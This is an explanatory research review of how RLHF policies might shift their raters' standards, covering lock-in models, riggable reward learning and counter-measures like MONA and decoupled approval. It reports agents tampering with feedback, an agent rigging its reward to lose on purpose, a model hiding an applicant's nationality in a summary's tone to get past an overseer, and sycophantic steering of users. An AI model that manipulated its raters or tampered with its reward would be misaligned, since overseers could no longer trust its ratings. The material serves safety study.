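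Cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every step, so looking over a longer period wasn't the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so its current reward tends to be higher and selection favors it. The same correlation can mislead a learner without any selection. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the algorithm ignored future rewards.

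The equivalent in RLHF would be to run several candidate models with separate groups of raters or users for a few weeks, then keep the one whose group rates it highest. In the two-round example, suppose the tone weight rises only to 0.6. The confident candidate has a lower total than the accurate one, but it scores 0.6 in the second round, compared with 0.5. A developer who looks only at the latest ratings would choose the confident candidate. Selection on final scores ignores the ratings a model lost earlier while influencing its raters, so it can favor a shift too small to raise the two-round total.

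Before OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in 2025, the model's offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. Those users were judging a model they had already been using, so it could have influenced their judgment. OpenAI hasn't reported whether their ratings rose as they used it, which would be one sign of such influence.

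Sharing raters among candidates could weaken this kind of selection. Anthropic showed its workers several snapshots of the model at once, so any change in the workers' standards would affect the ratings of every snapshot. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the next agent to arrive got the benefit of the previous agent's cooperation. This mostly removed the unwanted behavior in their simplest tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing a topic always increased users' interest in it. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

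### Short-sighted training on long-term measures

A developer can also lengthen the horizon by changing what the reward measures. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction includes time spent on later videos. After each deployment, the developer retrains the predictor on the new sessions.

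This cycle is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Retraining the predictor estimates the long-term value of each choice under the current system, and picking the choice with the highest estimate improves the system. If the estimates are accurate enough and the environment stays the same, the cycle converges on the policy that is best over the whole session. But real estimates are noisy, users change, and recommenders filter and rerank their suggestions, so it is unknown how close real systems get to this optimum.

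Ordinary preference data doesn't reward a model for shifting its raters, because a label for which of two responses is better doesn't measure what happens later. The training of Meta's AI characters comes closer to rewarding this, because the team selects training examples partly by predicting whether a user will keep chatting.

Other systems plan ahead explicitly. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender whose model of user feedback accounts for earlier items and reactions. To choose an item, the recommender can simulate several sequences, add up the predicted feedback for each, and show the first item of the sequence with the highest total. If earlier items change how users react to later ones, the feedback model can learn this and the planner can exploit it. The same method would work with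 a model of how raters' feedback depends on what they have already read, though there is no public record of a developer using such a model to train a language model.

### What a short horizon leaves in place

The obvious remedy is to optimize over a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA, which optimizes each step only for its own reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. They prove that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests.

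The overseer has to judge a step before seeing how it turns out. In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, and the researchers didn't want it to use the applicant's nationality. When they based approval of the summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. This suggests that an RLHF developer who scores first-round outputs by how well raters receive the second-round model could restore the incentive to shift raters.

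A short horizon also has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to miss some good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and they don't recommend it for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent a single response from flattering or misleading the person judging it. A longer horizon is sometimes better because it can account for harms that appear only later. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

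OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the withdrawn update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but it could make matters worse if they come to expect it, because training would then reward the model for having changed what satisfies them.

The case for a short horizon is mostly sound when paid raters compare single responses, and most RLHF pipelines already use one. These pipelines give the policy little reward for shifting raters from one round to the next. Steering is a more realistic concern where users provide the reward, or where their ratings decide which model a company releases.

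But removing the incentive doesn't keep raters' standards where they were. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. Suppose the starting model in the tone example writes mostly confident answers, because most answers in its instruction-tuning data were confident. Suppose also that reading these answers raises the raters' tone weight to 0.6 by the end of the first round. In the second round, the raters score the confident answer at 0.6 and the accurate one at 0.5, so a one-round learner reinforces the confident answer. The labels are the same as they would be if the policy had steered the raters, and shortening the horizon wouldn't have prevented the shift in their standards.

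Some recent proposals try to limit how much a system changes people's preferences, rather than its incentive to change them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites an argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment is a matter of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, then capping both the total difference and the shift in any one step. For raters, the baseline could be a group who read outputs from a fixed model. The caps would apply whether or not training had rewarded the shift, but a developer would first have to measure raters' standards well enough to detect a shift.

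## How shifts in rater standards build up over repeated rounds

A policy that optimizes only the current round can still lead raters to like whatever it produces. Each round of choices makes some outputs more common, so raters read more of them and may favor those outputs slightly more in the next round. A small shift could fade or grow, depending on how strongly each step affects the next. Nobody has followed human raters through such a loop, so the existing work consists of mathematical models and simulations.

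### A model in which both sides change

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a platform that retrains a generative model on the outputs its users pick. In each round, the model generates K candidates and a user chooses one. Every output x has a list of features φ(x), such as how confident or how accurate it is. Users have a matching list of weights w, and the score r(x) is the sum of each feature times its weight. The chance of choosing candidate x is

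e^(τ·r(x)) / Σ e^(τ·r(x_j))

where the sum runs over all K candidates. Here τ sets how sharply users choose, and it has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient of earlier formulas. With K = 2 and τ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The developer then trains the next model on the chosen outputs. If K is large and training reproduces the chosen data exactly, an output with share p(x) gets the new share

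p′(x) = p(x) · e^(τ·r(x)) / Σ p(z) · e^(τ·r(z))

where this sum runs over all possible outputs z. Finally, the users' weights move toward the average features φ̄(p′) of the new model's outputs:

w′ = (1 − β) · w + β · φ̄(p′)

The drift rate β lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 would keep preferences fixed.

The formula for p′ has the same form as the exact solution of the KL-penalized RLHF objective, even though this model has no reward model or KL penalty. The forms match when the previous round's policy is the reference model and the penalty coefficient is 1/τ. The model therefore best describes a pipeline that keeps training its latest policy and uses that policy as the reference for the next round.

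### Two answers, round by round

Suppose a policy can give a confident answer with features (1, 0) or an accurate answer with features (0, 1), and it gives the confident one 90% of the time. Raters start with weights of 0.45 on confidence and 0.55 on accuracy, so they slightly prefer the accurate answer. Let τ be 1 and K be large.

With fixed preferences, the ratio of confident to accurate answers is multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, each round. The accurate answer takes 22 rounds to become the more common one, and its share then approaches 100%.

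With β = 0.5, the first round of training is the same, and the confident answer's share falls to 89%. The raters' weights then move halfway from (0.45, 0.55) to (0.89, 0.11), reaching about (0.67, 0.33). The raters now prefer the confident answer, so its share rises from the second round on. The table shows the share of confident answers under three drift rates.

| After round | Fixed preferences | β = 0.01 | β = 0.5 |
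|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 86% | 99% |
| 10 | 77% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | just under 50% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 6% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

A drift rate of 0.5 is probably unrealistic for a single round, but even 0.01 changes which answer wins. At 0.01, the confident answer's share falls to 82% by round 14, and then the raters' preference reverses. The chance that a rater picks the confident answer over the accurate one rises by only about one percentage point in the first five rounds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured a shift of the same size after eight weeks of covert persuasion, though on political questions.

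Such slow drift matters here because the raters were almost evenly divided at the start, so fixed preferences would also have corrected the policy slowly. If they had started at (0.3, 0.7), a drift rate of 0.01 would have been too low to prevent the correction, and the accurate answer would have overtaken the other in the sixth round. The loop is most likely to reverse a weak preference for something the policy rarely does.

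Restarting the policy from the same instruction-tuned model each round, as Anthropic's team did, removes part of the build-up, because only the raters' weights carry over. Suppose that starting model gives the confident answer 90% of the time and serves as the reference throughout, with a penalty coefficient of 1. The ideal policy gives the confident answer 89% of the time with fixed preferences and settles at about 96% with β = 0.5, so the confident answer does not take over completely. Stronger optimization removes much of this protection. At a coefficient of 0.1, the policy gives the confident answer 77% of the time with fixed preferences and more than 99.9% with β = 0.5.

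### When a head start locks in

Wei and colleagues first analyze training that uses only outputs the users chose. Every output is then a possible end point, because the model and the users' weights stop changing if the model produces only that output and the weights match its features. Which end point the system reaches depends on where it starts.

They prove that an output locks in, with its share rising to 100%, if its starting share is high enough and the users' starting weights are close enough to its features. Both thresholds depend on γ, the smallest lead the output would have over any rival if the weights matched its features exactly. For two answers with no features in common, γ is 1. With τ = 1 and large K, the proof then requires a starting share above 87.5% and starting weights within a distance of 0.25 from the output's features.

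The confident answer in the example meets the condition on its share, but the raters' weights of (0.45, 0.55) are about 0.78 away from (1, 0), far outside the guaranteed range. The answer still locks in, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

The two conditions also exclude the most worrying cases. Whenever both hold, users already prefer the output to all its rivals, so it would win even if preferences were fixed. The theorem shows that the loop won't displace an output that is both common and preferred. It doesn't cover a common output that overcomes an initial preference against it, as in the example, though the same equations allow this.

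The theorem also requires every rival to have different features. If two outputs have identical features, users can't tell them apart, and neither gains on the other. A tone or a format may therefore lock in while the wording and content continue to vary.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) find a similar threshold for beliefs. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from the people's estimates, and the people treat its answer as independent evidence, even though it already contains their views. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. If (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ is greater than 1, the group almost surely settles on a false value with growing confidence. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough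 to cross this threshold.

A change in a rater's standards differs from a false estimate, because taste in tone has no correct value. But the double counting is similar in RLHF, where a developer treats new labels as independent evidence about quality even if earlier outputs helped shape them. Qiu and colleagues also examined logs of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions, though in some cases it rose over time. These messages record what people asked for, so they can't show whether anyone judged the answers differently.

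### Mixing in reference data

A developer can also train on data from a source that doesn't change, such as human-written text. Wei and colleagues call the share of training data that comes from users' choices η, so the remaining 1 − η is reference data. They prove that the system has exactly one equilibrium, and reaches it from any starting point, if

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ)

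L_p limits how much a change in the model's outputs can affect the next round of training, and L_w limits the effect of a change in the users' weights. With fixed preferences, the condition is only η · L_p < 1, so the extra term is there because preferences can drift.

These constants allow for the worst case, and they make the guarantee very demanding. At τ = 1, it requires more than 99.7% reference data, at which point the users' choices barely affect the model. The two-answer example needs much less. If the reference data contains both answers equally often, the same equations give a single equilibrium whenever

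η < 1 / (1 + τ/2)

At τ = 1, reference data then has to make up just over a third of the total to leave a single equilibrium in this example, whereas any amount would be enough with fixed preferences. Below that share, drift lets the starting point decide the outcome even when a developer adds some reference data. With 20% reference data and β = 0.5, the confident answer settles at about 81%, compared with about 40% under fixed preferences.

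Raters lose their original standards in this model even when there is only one equilibrium. At every equilibrium, the raters' weights equal the average features of the outputs, and nothing remains of the weights they started with. When the equilibrium is unique, the reference data, its share and the sharpness of choice determine both the outputs and what raters like. In this model, a developer who adds reference data to preserve variety is therefore also choosing the raters' eventual standards.

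Wei and colleagues propose using this deliberately, with an algorithm that searches for the cheapest reference data that keeps selected features above a minimum level.

### Experiments with simulated preferences

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator produced 10,000 images. The researchers used the choice formula to select 5,000, then trained the generator on those. An image classifier supplied the features, and the drift formula updated the weights. No person chose the images and the drift was assumed, so the experiments can't provide evidence that people's preferences drift.

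When the simulated preferences initially favored airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95%, and cats became the dominant class when the preferences initially favored cats. Replacing 90% of each training set with evenly mixed real images kept all ten classes at similar shares in both cases.

A smaller experiment with GPT-2 gave similar results. The model wrote news texts in four categories, and when the simulated preferences favored sports, sports made up more than 90% of its output by round 10. The theory fit less well here. Even when the researchers trained GPT-2 only on an even mix of real articles, it didn't produce the four categories equally often.

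These runs provide little evidence about the effect of drift. Wei and colleagues set β to 0.01, so even after 20 rounds the weights kept about 82% of their starting values. The image classes also started with roughly equal shares, so no class had a head start large enough to overcome the initial preference. The class that the simulated users favored from the beginning won, and it would presumably have won with fixed preferences too.

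When the researchers raised β to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly. The early outputs were still a mixture of all ten classes, so preferences shifted toward that mixture, which weakened the selection. Drift in preferences toward the outputs raters see can therefore delay or cause a takeover, depending on whether the favored output starts out rare or common.

The experiments are more informative about reference data, although the theorem doesn't explain their success. They used τ = 5, for which the guarantee holds only if fewer than one example in ten billion is user-selected, but in the stable runs one in ten was. Training was also much slower than the idealized formula predicts. Under the formula, airplanes would rise from 10% to about 94% in a single round, but a different image generator reached only 58–59% after ten rounds. Wei and colleagues attribute its slower pace to declining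 image quality.

They also tested the algorithm for choosing reference data, aiming to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8%. When an even mix of real images made up half of the training data, all four were below 8% at round 20. The algorithm's mix kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the training data, at about 7% higher cost.

### If raters tire of what they see

Wei and colleagues assume that preferences move toward what people see. In an appendix, they consider drift that levels off or varies in speed, but always in the same direction. Laboratory studies have found both assimilation and contrast, so preferences may also move away from what people see.

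*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) compares three rules for how recommendations might change a user's preferences. The mere-exposure rule moves preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system shows, which is essentially Wei and colleagues' update. The operant-conditioning rule moves preferences toward items that were better than expected and away from items that were worse. Under the hedonic-adaptation rule, preferences return to a personal baseline regardless of what the system shows.

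In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, the conditioning rule produced cycles. When a recommender always showed the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's interest grew at first. Expectations then caught up, and a slight disappointment grew into a slump until the user lost interest altogether. They found no such cycles in the psychological studies they reviewed, so the pattern may be an artifact of their formula. Still, the simulations show that a plausible rule doesn't have to lead to lock-in.

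Contrast can be added to the two-answer example by reversing the drift, so that a trait loses value as it becomes common. The change has to be in the weight of each trait, since a uniform shift would cancel in comparisons. The raters' weight on confidence now moves toward the current share of accurate answers, and their weight on accuracy moves toward the share of confident ones. With β = 0.5 and the same starting point, the confident answer falls from 90% to 54% in five rounds, dips to about 45% by round 8, and then settles at 50%. The loop now corrects itself, although it can overshoot. With β = 1 and τ above 4, the policy never settles and keeps swinging between the two answers.

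A self-correcting loop doesn't preserve the raters' standards either. The raters began with a slight preference for accurate answers, which would have led to a fully accurate policy if it had stayed fixed. Under contrast, raters tire of whichever answer is more common, so the policy ends up with an even mix. That mix no longer reflects their original view of which answer was better, though a developer might welcome the variety.

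A pull back to a baseline would give the original standards some lasting influence, but perhaps not enough to preserve the raters' original preference. Suppose that exposure pulls the raters' weights toward the current outputs while hedonic adaptation pulls them back to (0.45, 0.55). If the policy gives only confident answers, the weights settle at an average of (1, 0) and (0.45, 0.55), with each pull counting in proportion to its strength. The raters will still prefer the confident answer unless the pull from adaptation is more than ten times as strong as the pull from exposure.

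Raters' standards could also shift in different directions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people whose preferences move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Affinity, the measure of liking, runs from −1 to 1. With a step size of 0.1, someone who starts with an affinity of 0.2 for an item reaches about 0.81 after seeing it 20 times, and someone who starts at −0.2 reaches about −0.81. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can get close to the highest possible ratings over time by finding something a user mildly likes and recommending it repeatedly. They note that boredom would have the opposite effect.

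If raters behaved this way, mild preferences for or against a confident tone would become strong ones. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices might then change very little, because the opposing preferences would partly cancel out. The drift would appear mainly as growing disagreement between raters, whereas in Wei and colleagues' model raters shift in the same direction.

### What fixed simulated raters leave out

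Most simulations of iterated RLHF keep the rater fixed. They are useful for studying errors in the reward model, but they can't show a policy changing its raters, however many rounds they include.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and the same 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and optimized the policy against these smaller models. They also used the gold model to measure true quality.

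The gap between the trained reward models' scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but only slightly after the third. The most reliable method was to train each reward model on all labels collected so far and restart the policy from the instruction-tuned model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

With human raters, the same narrowing gap would be harder to interpret. The reward model might have learned the raters' preferences better, or the raters might have come to like what the policy produces. Wolf and colleagues can rule out the second explanation because their gold model never changes, but a developer who has only each round's new labels can't.

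The advantage of keeping all the old labels may also depend on raters' standards staying the same. In the simulation, every extra label provides information about the same preferences. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, raters score the confident answer 0.1 points below the accurate one in the first round and 0.34 points above it in the second. Pooling slows the loop in this case, but a reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from both rounds would still favor the confident answer by about 0.12 points.

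Chen and colleagues also study repeated rounds, assuming that the rate at which raters prefer one response to another is fixed for each pair. They vary how closely the reference model follows the latest policy and how many of the compared responses come from that policy. When the reference model is always the latest policy and raters rank the responses consistently enough, the policy ends up producing only the top one. If preferences instead form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can oscillate indefinitely.

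To test this, they built preference tables for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Of these, 4,924 had a consistent ranking and 118 contained cycles. Making the reference model follow the policy more closely, or making the updates stronger or more on-policy, reduced variety in the consistent cases and increased swings in the cyclic ones.

Outputs can narrow or swing between styles even when raters' standards stay fixed, so neither pattern is evidence that raters have changed. This makes simulations with fixed raters a valuable control. If a real pipeline behaves like the simulations, its behavior can be explained without rater drift.

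A simulation could include the missing effect by letting the gold model's weights change with the outputs it has judged. Researchers could then score the final policy with the original weights and with the changed ones, and compare the results with a run that used fixed weights. But they would have to choose the speed, direction and persistence of the drift themselves, as Wei and colleagues did, because nobody has measured any of these in preference raters. In the two-answer example, the direction of the drift alone determines whether the policy gives only confident answers or an even mix.

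## Which ways of collecting data the model cannot influence

A developer can keep a policy from changing its raters by never showing them its outputs. In offline collection, people label all the comparisons before training starts, so the trained policy can't have affected their standards. But most developers eventually collect more labels, often from people who have read the previous policy's outputs. Offline collection therefore prevents this influence within a single training run, but only slows it when a developer keeps refreshing the data.

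Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) make this distinction precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it, and ask whether the agent's actions can affect which reward function it learns.

### Advice from two parents

In their main example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and asks one parent. That parent's recommendation determines the child's reward function. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function R_B and only 1 under the doctor reward function R_D. How much the child can influence the outcome depends on what the parents are likely to say.

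| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | None, because both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not the chance of getting it | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

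The general definitions use the agent's history h, which is the full sequence of its actions and observations. A learning process gives each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h). It is uninfluenceable if there is a distribution P(R | μ), depending only on the environment μ, such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't affect which reward function goes with that environment.

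The process is unriggable if the expected reward function

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise, it is riggable. When the parents answer independently, the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks. When the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if the child asks the father.

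Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. If the parents' answers are independent, the mother might say "banker" when the father would have said "doctor". The child would learn a different reward function from each, so the environment alone doesn't determine which one is right.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because rewards for white winning and for black winning are equally likely either way. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

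They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of environments is large enough. For the independent parents, the constructed reward function is 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D if both would say "banker", and (R_B + R_D)/2 if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so the expected reward function is R_B, as in the original process. Because the two processes have the same optimal policies, the chess agent would still lose on purpose under the uninfluenceable version, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with an unriggable process will behave well.

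### When raters' standards depend on what they read

The same definitions apply to a pool of raters. Suppose the raters will end up with one of two standards. The strict one penalizes confident claims that lack support, and the lenient one doesn't. If the policy writes in a mixture of styles, there is a 20% chance that the raters become lenient. If it floods them with confident answers, the chance is 60%. Writing R_L and R_S for the lenient and strict reward functions, the expected reward function is

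0.2·R_L + 0.8·R_S with mixed styles, and 0.6·R_L + 0.4·R_S with flooding

These differ, so the process is riggable. If the raters' standards were already settled, so that the chance of leniency was 20% whatever they read, the process would be uninfluenceable, and labels would only reveal what the raters already thought. The intermediate case could arise if the policy affected which of two vendors labeled its outputs. If each vendor's raters independently had a 20% chance of being lenient, the choice of vendor could change the learned reward but not its expected value.

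An agent may choose rigging even when another choice would score higher under every reward function. In the parents example, suppose the parents are sure to disagree, and asking the mother loses the child one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. But asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function.

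Similarly, suppose the policy's outputs earn 1.0 under the lenient standard and 0.5 under the strict one, and flooding the raters lowers both rewards by 0.1 but raises the weight on the lenient standard from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected reward is 0.2 · 1.0 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6 without flooding and 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.7 with it. A policy that planned ahead would flood the raters, even though both strict and lenient raters would then rate its outputs lower.

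Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an optimal agent never does it when the learning process is unriggable. A riggable process doesn't always lead to it, but its reward functions can always be replaced with others, keeping the same probabilities, so that the optimal agent does it.

They also trained agents with Q-learning in a small grid containing the two parents, money for a banker to collect and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step cost 0.1 points. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother before collecting the money and earned 9.5 points in total. An agent that already counted the mother's answer as correct went straight to the money and earned 9.9.

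When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the first agent didn't ask. Without an answer, it treated each career as 50% likely to be right, so it calculated that going straight to the money was worth 4.9, but the true reward was −0.1. In RLHF, the equivalent would be a policy that avoids outputs whose labels would teach the reward model a stricter standard.

### Asking what raters would otherwise have preferred

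Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it is told to maximize whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own function in the envelope, but that function provides no information about what would otherwise have been there.

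In general, the developer picks a default policy π₀ and uses the reward function that the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The right-hand side doesn't include the policy the agent actually follows. For raters, the default might be a frozen model, and the target would be the standards they would have had after reading only that model's outputs.

Much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the default. In the grid, the researchers chose a default policy of walking to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. For raters, there is no obvious equivalent of leaving them alone, because they have to read something before they can judge it. Raters who read a frozen model's mostly confident answers could form different standards from raters who read careful human answers, and both sets of answers would be valid defaults. *AI Alignment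 with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence as any departure from how a person's reward function would have evolved if the system had done nothing, and similarly acknowledges that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice.

The counterfactual approach can also discard useful changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyzes these designs with causal diagrams, points out that an agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose a new policy starts inventing citations, and raters learn to check for them. Raters who had read only the frozen model's outputs might never have learned to check, in which case the counterfactual approach would ignore what the raters learned.

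The same paper considers a more direct approach, in which the agent assumes a fixed intended reward function and treats everything people tell it as evidence about that function. This agent could correct for raters becoming more tolerant of confident claims after reading many of them, but only if it had the probability of each label given the intended reward and the raters' history. It can't learn these probabilities from the data, because nobody observes the intended reward. The designer has to specify them in advance, which means deciding how much of a change in the labels is drift and how much is better judgment.

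Both approaches can take a lot of computation. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a simpler approach. At each step, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it samples independently from the same policy. If the action it takes tampers with the feedback, the tampering therefore raises the score of the action it asked about, which is usually a different one.

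They tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback passed through blocks in that world, which an agent could move to change its recorded score. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent that optimized only immediate approval, using a policy-gradient algorithm, did so in 18%. Adding the separate question reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback didn't pass through the blocks.

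The proof relies on tampering having the same effect on all feedback. Let c be the amount that the agent's action adds to the score, and let k be the action it asks about. Since the agent samples the two independently, the average effect on the policy gradient is

E[c · ∇ log π(k)] = E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)] = 0

because the second factor is always zero. The equivalent for raters would be to have them read one set of outputs and then judge another. If reading made them more generous toward everything, the policy would gain nothing from it. But pairwise comparison already removes that kind of shift. If reading confident answers makes raters fonder of confident answers in particular, c also depends on k, and the expression no longer splits into two factors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover actions that raise the scores of similar actions, and think their assumption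 is too strong for many real settings.

### Which link each method breaks

A policy can change its own reward through its raters only if they read its outputs, reading them changes the raters' standards, and the developer trains on labels the raters give afterwards. Preventing any one of these is enough to stop the effect, but some methods do so only temporarily.

| Source of the labels | What it prevents | Can the policy influence its reward through raters? |
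|---|---|---|
| One batch labeled before training | Raters reading the trained policy's outputs before they label | No, for that training run |
| A frozen model's outputs, labeled over months | Raters reading the policy's outputs as part of the project | No, unless they encounter them elsewhere |
| Logged comparisons from earlier releases | Raters reading the new policy's outputs before they label | No, but earlier releases may already have influenced it |
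| A frozen AI judge fitted to human labels | Reading from changing the judge | No, until the developer refits it |
| Raters who use the deployed model outside work | Nothing | Yes, whenever the developer collects new labels |

When all the preference labels are collected in a single batch before training, nothing the policy does can change them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the responses in such a batch may come from the instruction-tuned model, which is usually also the starting point for the new policy. If so, the raters may have adapted to a model similar to the policy, but not to anything the policy learned during training.

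This protection ends if the developer collects more feedback from people who have read the trained policy's outputs. A second batch of labels from the same raters would let those outputs affect the feedback, and so would asking people who have used several trained policies for a while to choose which one to release. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common way to hide an incentive to change people, but warn that it is "potentially brittle" if developers don't know what could reveal the incentive again.

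Fixed-distribution collection can run for months without giving the policy any influence, but only if both the prompts and the responses come from a fixed source. Suppose a developer has a frozen model write all the responses but takes the prompts from recent conversations with the current policy. A policy that encourages users to ask for emotional support would change what raters read, even though it wrote none of the responses.

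Raters may also see the policy's outputs on another job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers may rotate between safety labeling and preference ranking for the same vendor, and that the effects of one task may carry over into the other. If the same people label a frozen model's outputs in the morning and test the current policy in the afternoon, using the frozen model no longer isolates them from the current policy. Outsiders usually can't check for this because RLHF datasets seldom record what raters have already read.

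Whether a model can influence logged comparisons depends on whether we consider one model or a series of them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on the PRISM ratings, which 1,500 people had given to 21 older models in 2023. The fine-tuned model couldn't have influenced those people. But when a company trains each release on comparisons that people made while using the previous one, each release can affect the reward for the next, which makes this on-policy collection with a delay of one release.

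A frozen AI judge starts each comparison in the same state, so earlier confident answers don't affect how it judges later ones. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem that *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes for learned reward models in general. Text in a response could also sway a language model judge, but only for that comparison.

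Whatever affected the human labels used to fit the judge also affects the judge. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a language model's suggestions while labeling subjective material shifted their labels toward the model's and reported more confidence. Models also scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people who hadn't seen suggestions. If a developer shows a judge's verdicts to raters and then refits the judge to their answers, the judge will partly be learning from its own verdicts, even if it is frozen between refits.

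### Reading the model outside work

Even if a frozen model writes every response that raters label, the raters may still read the current policy's answers when they use the deployed model in their own time. By December 2026, more than a billion people used AI, so it would be hard to find raters with no such exposure.

When Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet 92% still endorsed the preferences they had stated in 2023. This suggests that people's general views about good AI behavior can stay the same through a large increase in use. But someone can keep endorsing "concise" answers while changing what they count as concise, and stated preferences wouldn't reveal that change.

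There are other signs that exposure outside work affects people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) used more than a million hours of recorded speech and found that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) cautions that these words may already have been spreading, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without language models. People who say "delve" more often also don't necessarily prefer answers that contain it.

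*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) studied something closer to how people judge outputs. People who used AI writing tools every day were more comfortable reading text as an AI generated it than less frequent users were. Those who used the tools at least weekly also trusted them more, though the difference was small. Using the tools may have made people more comfortable, but people who were already comfortable may also have chosen to use them more.

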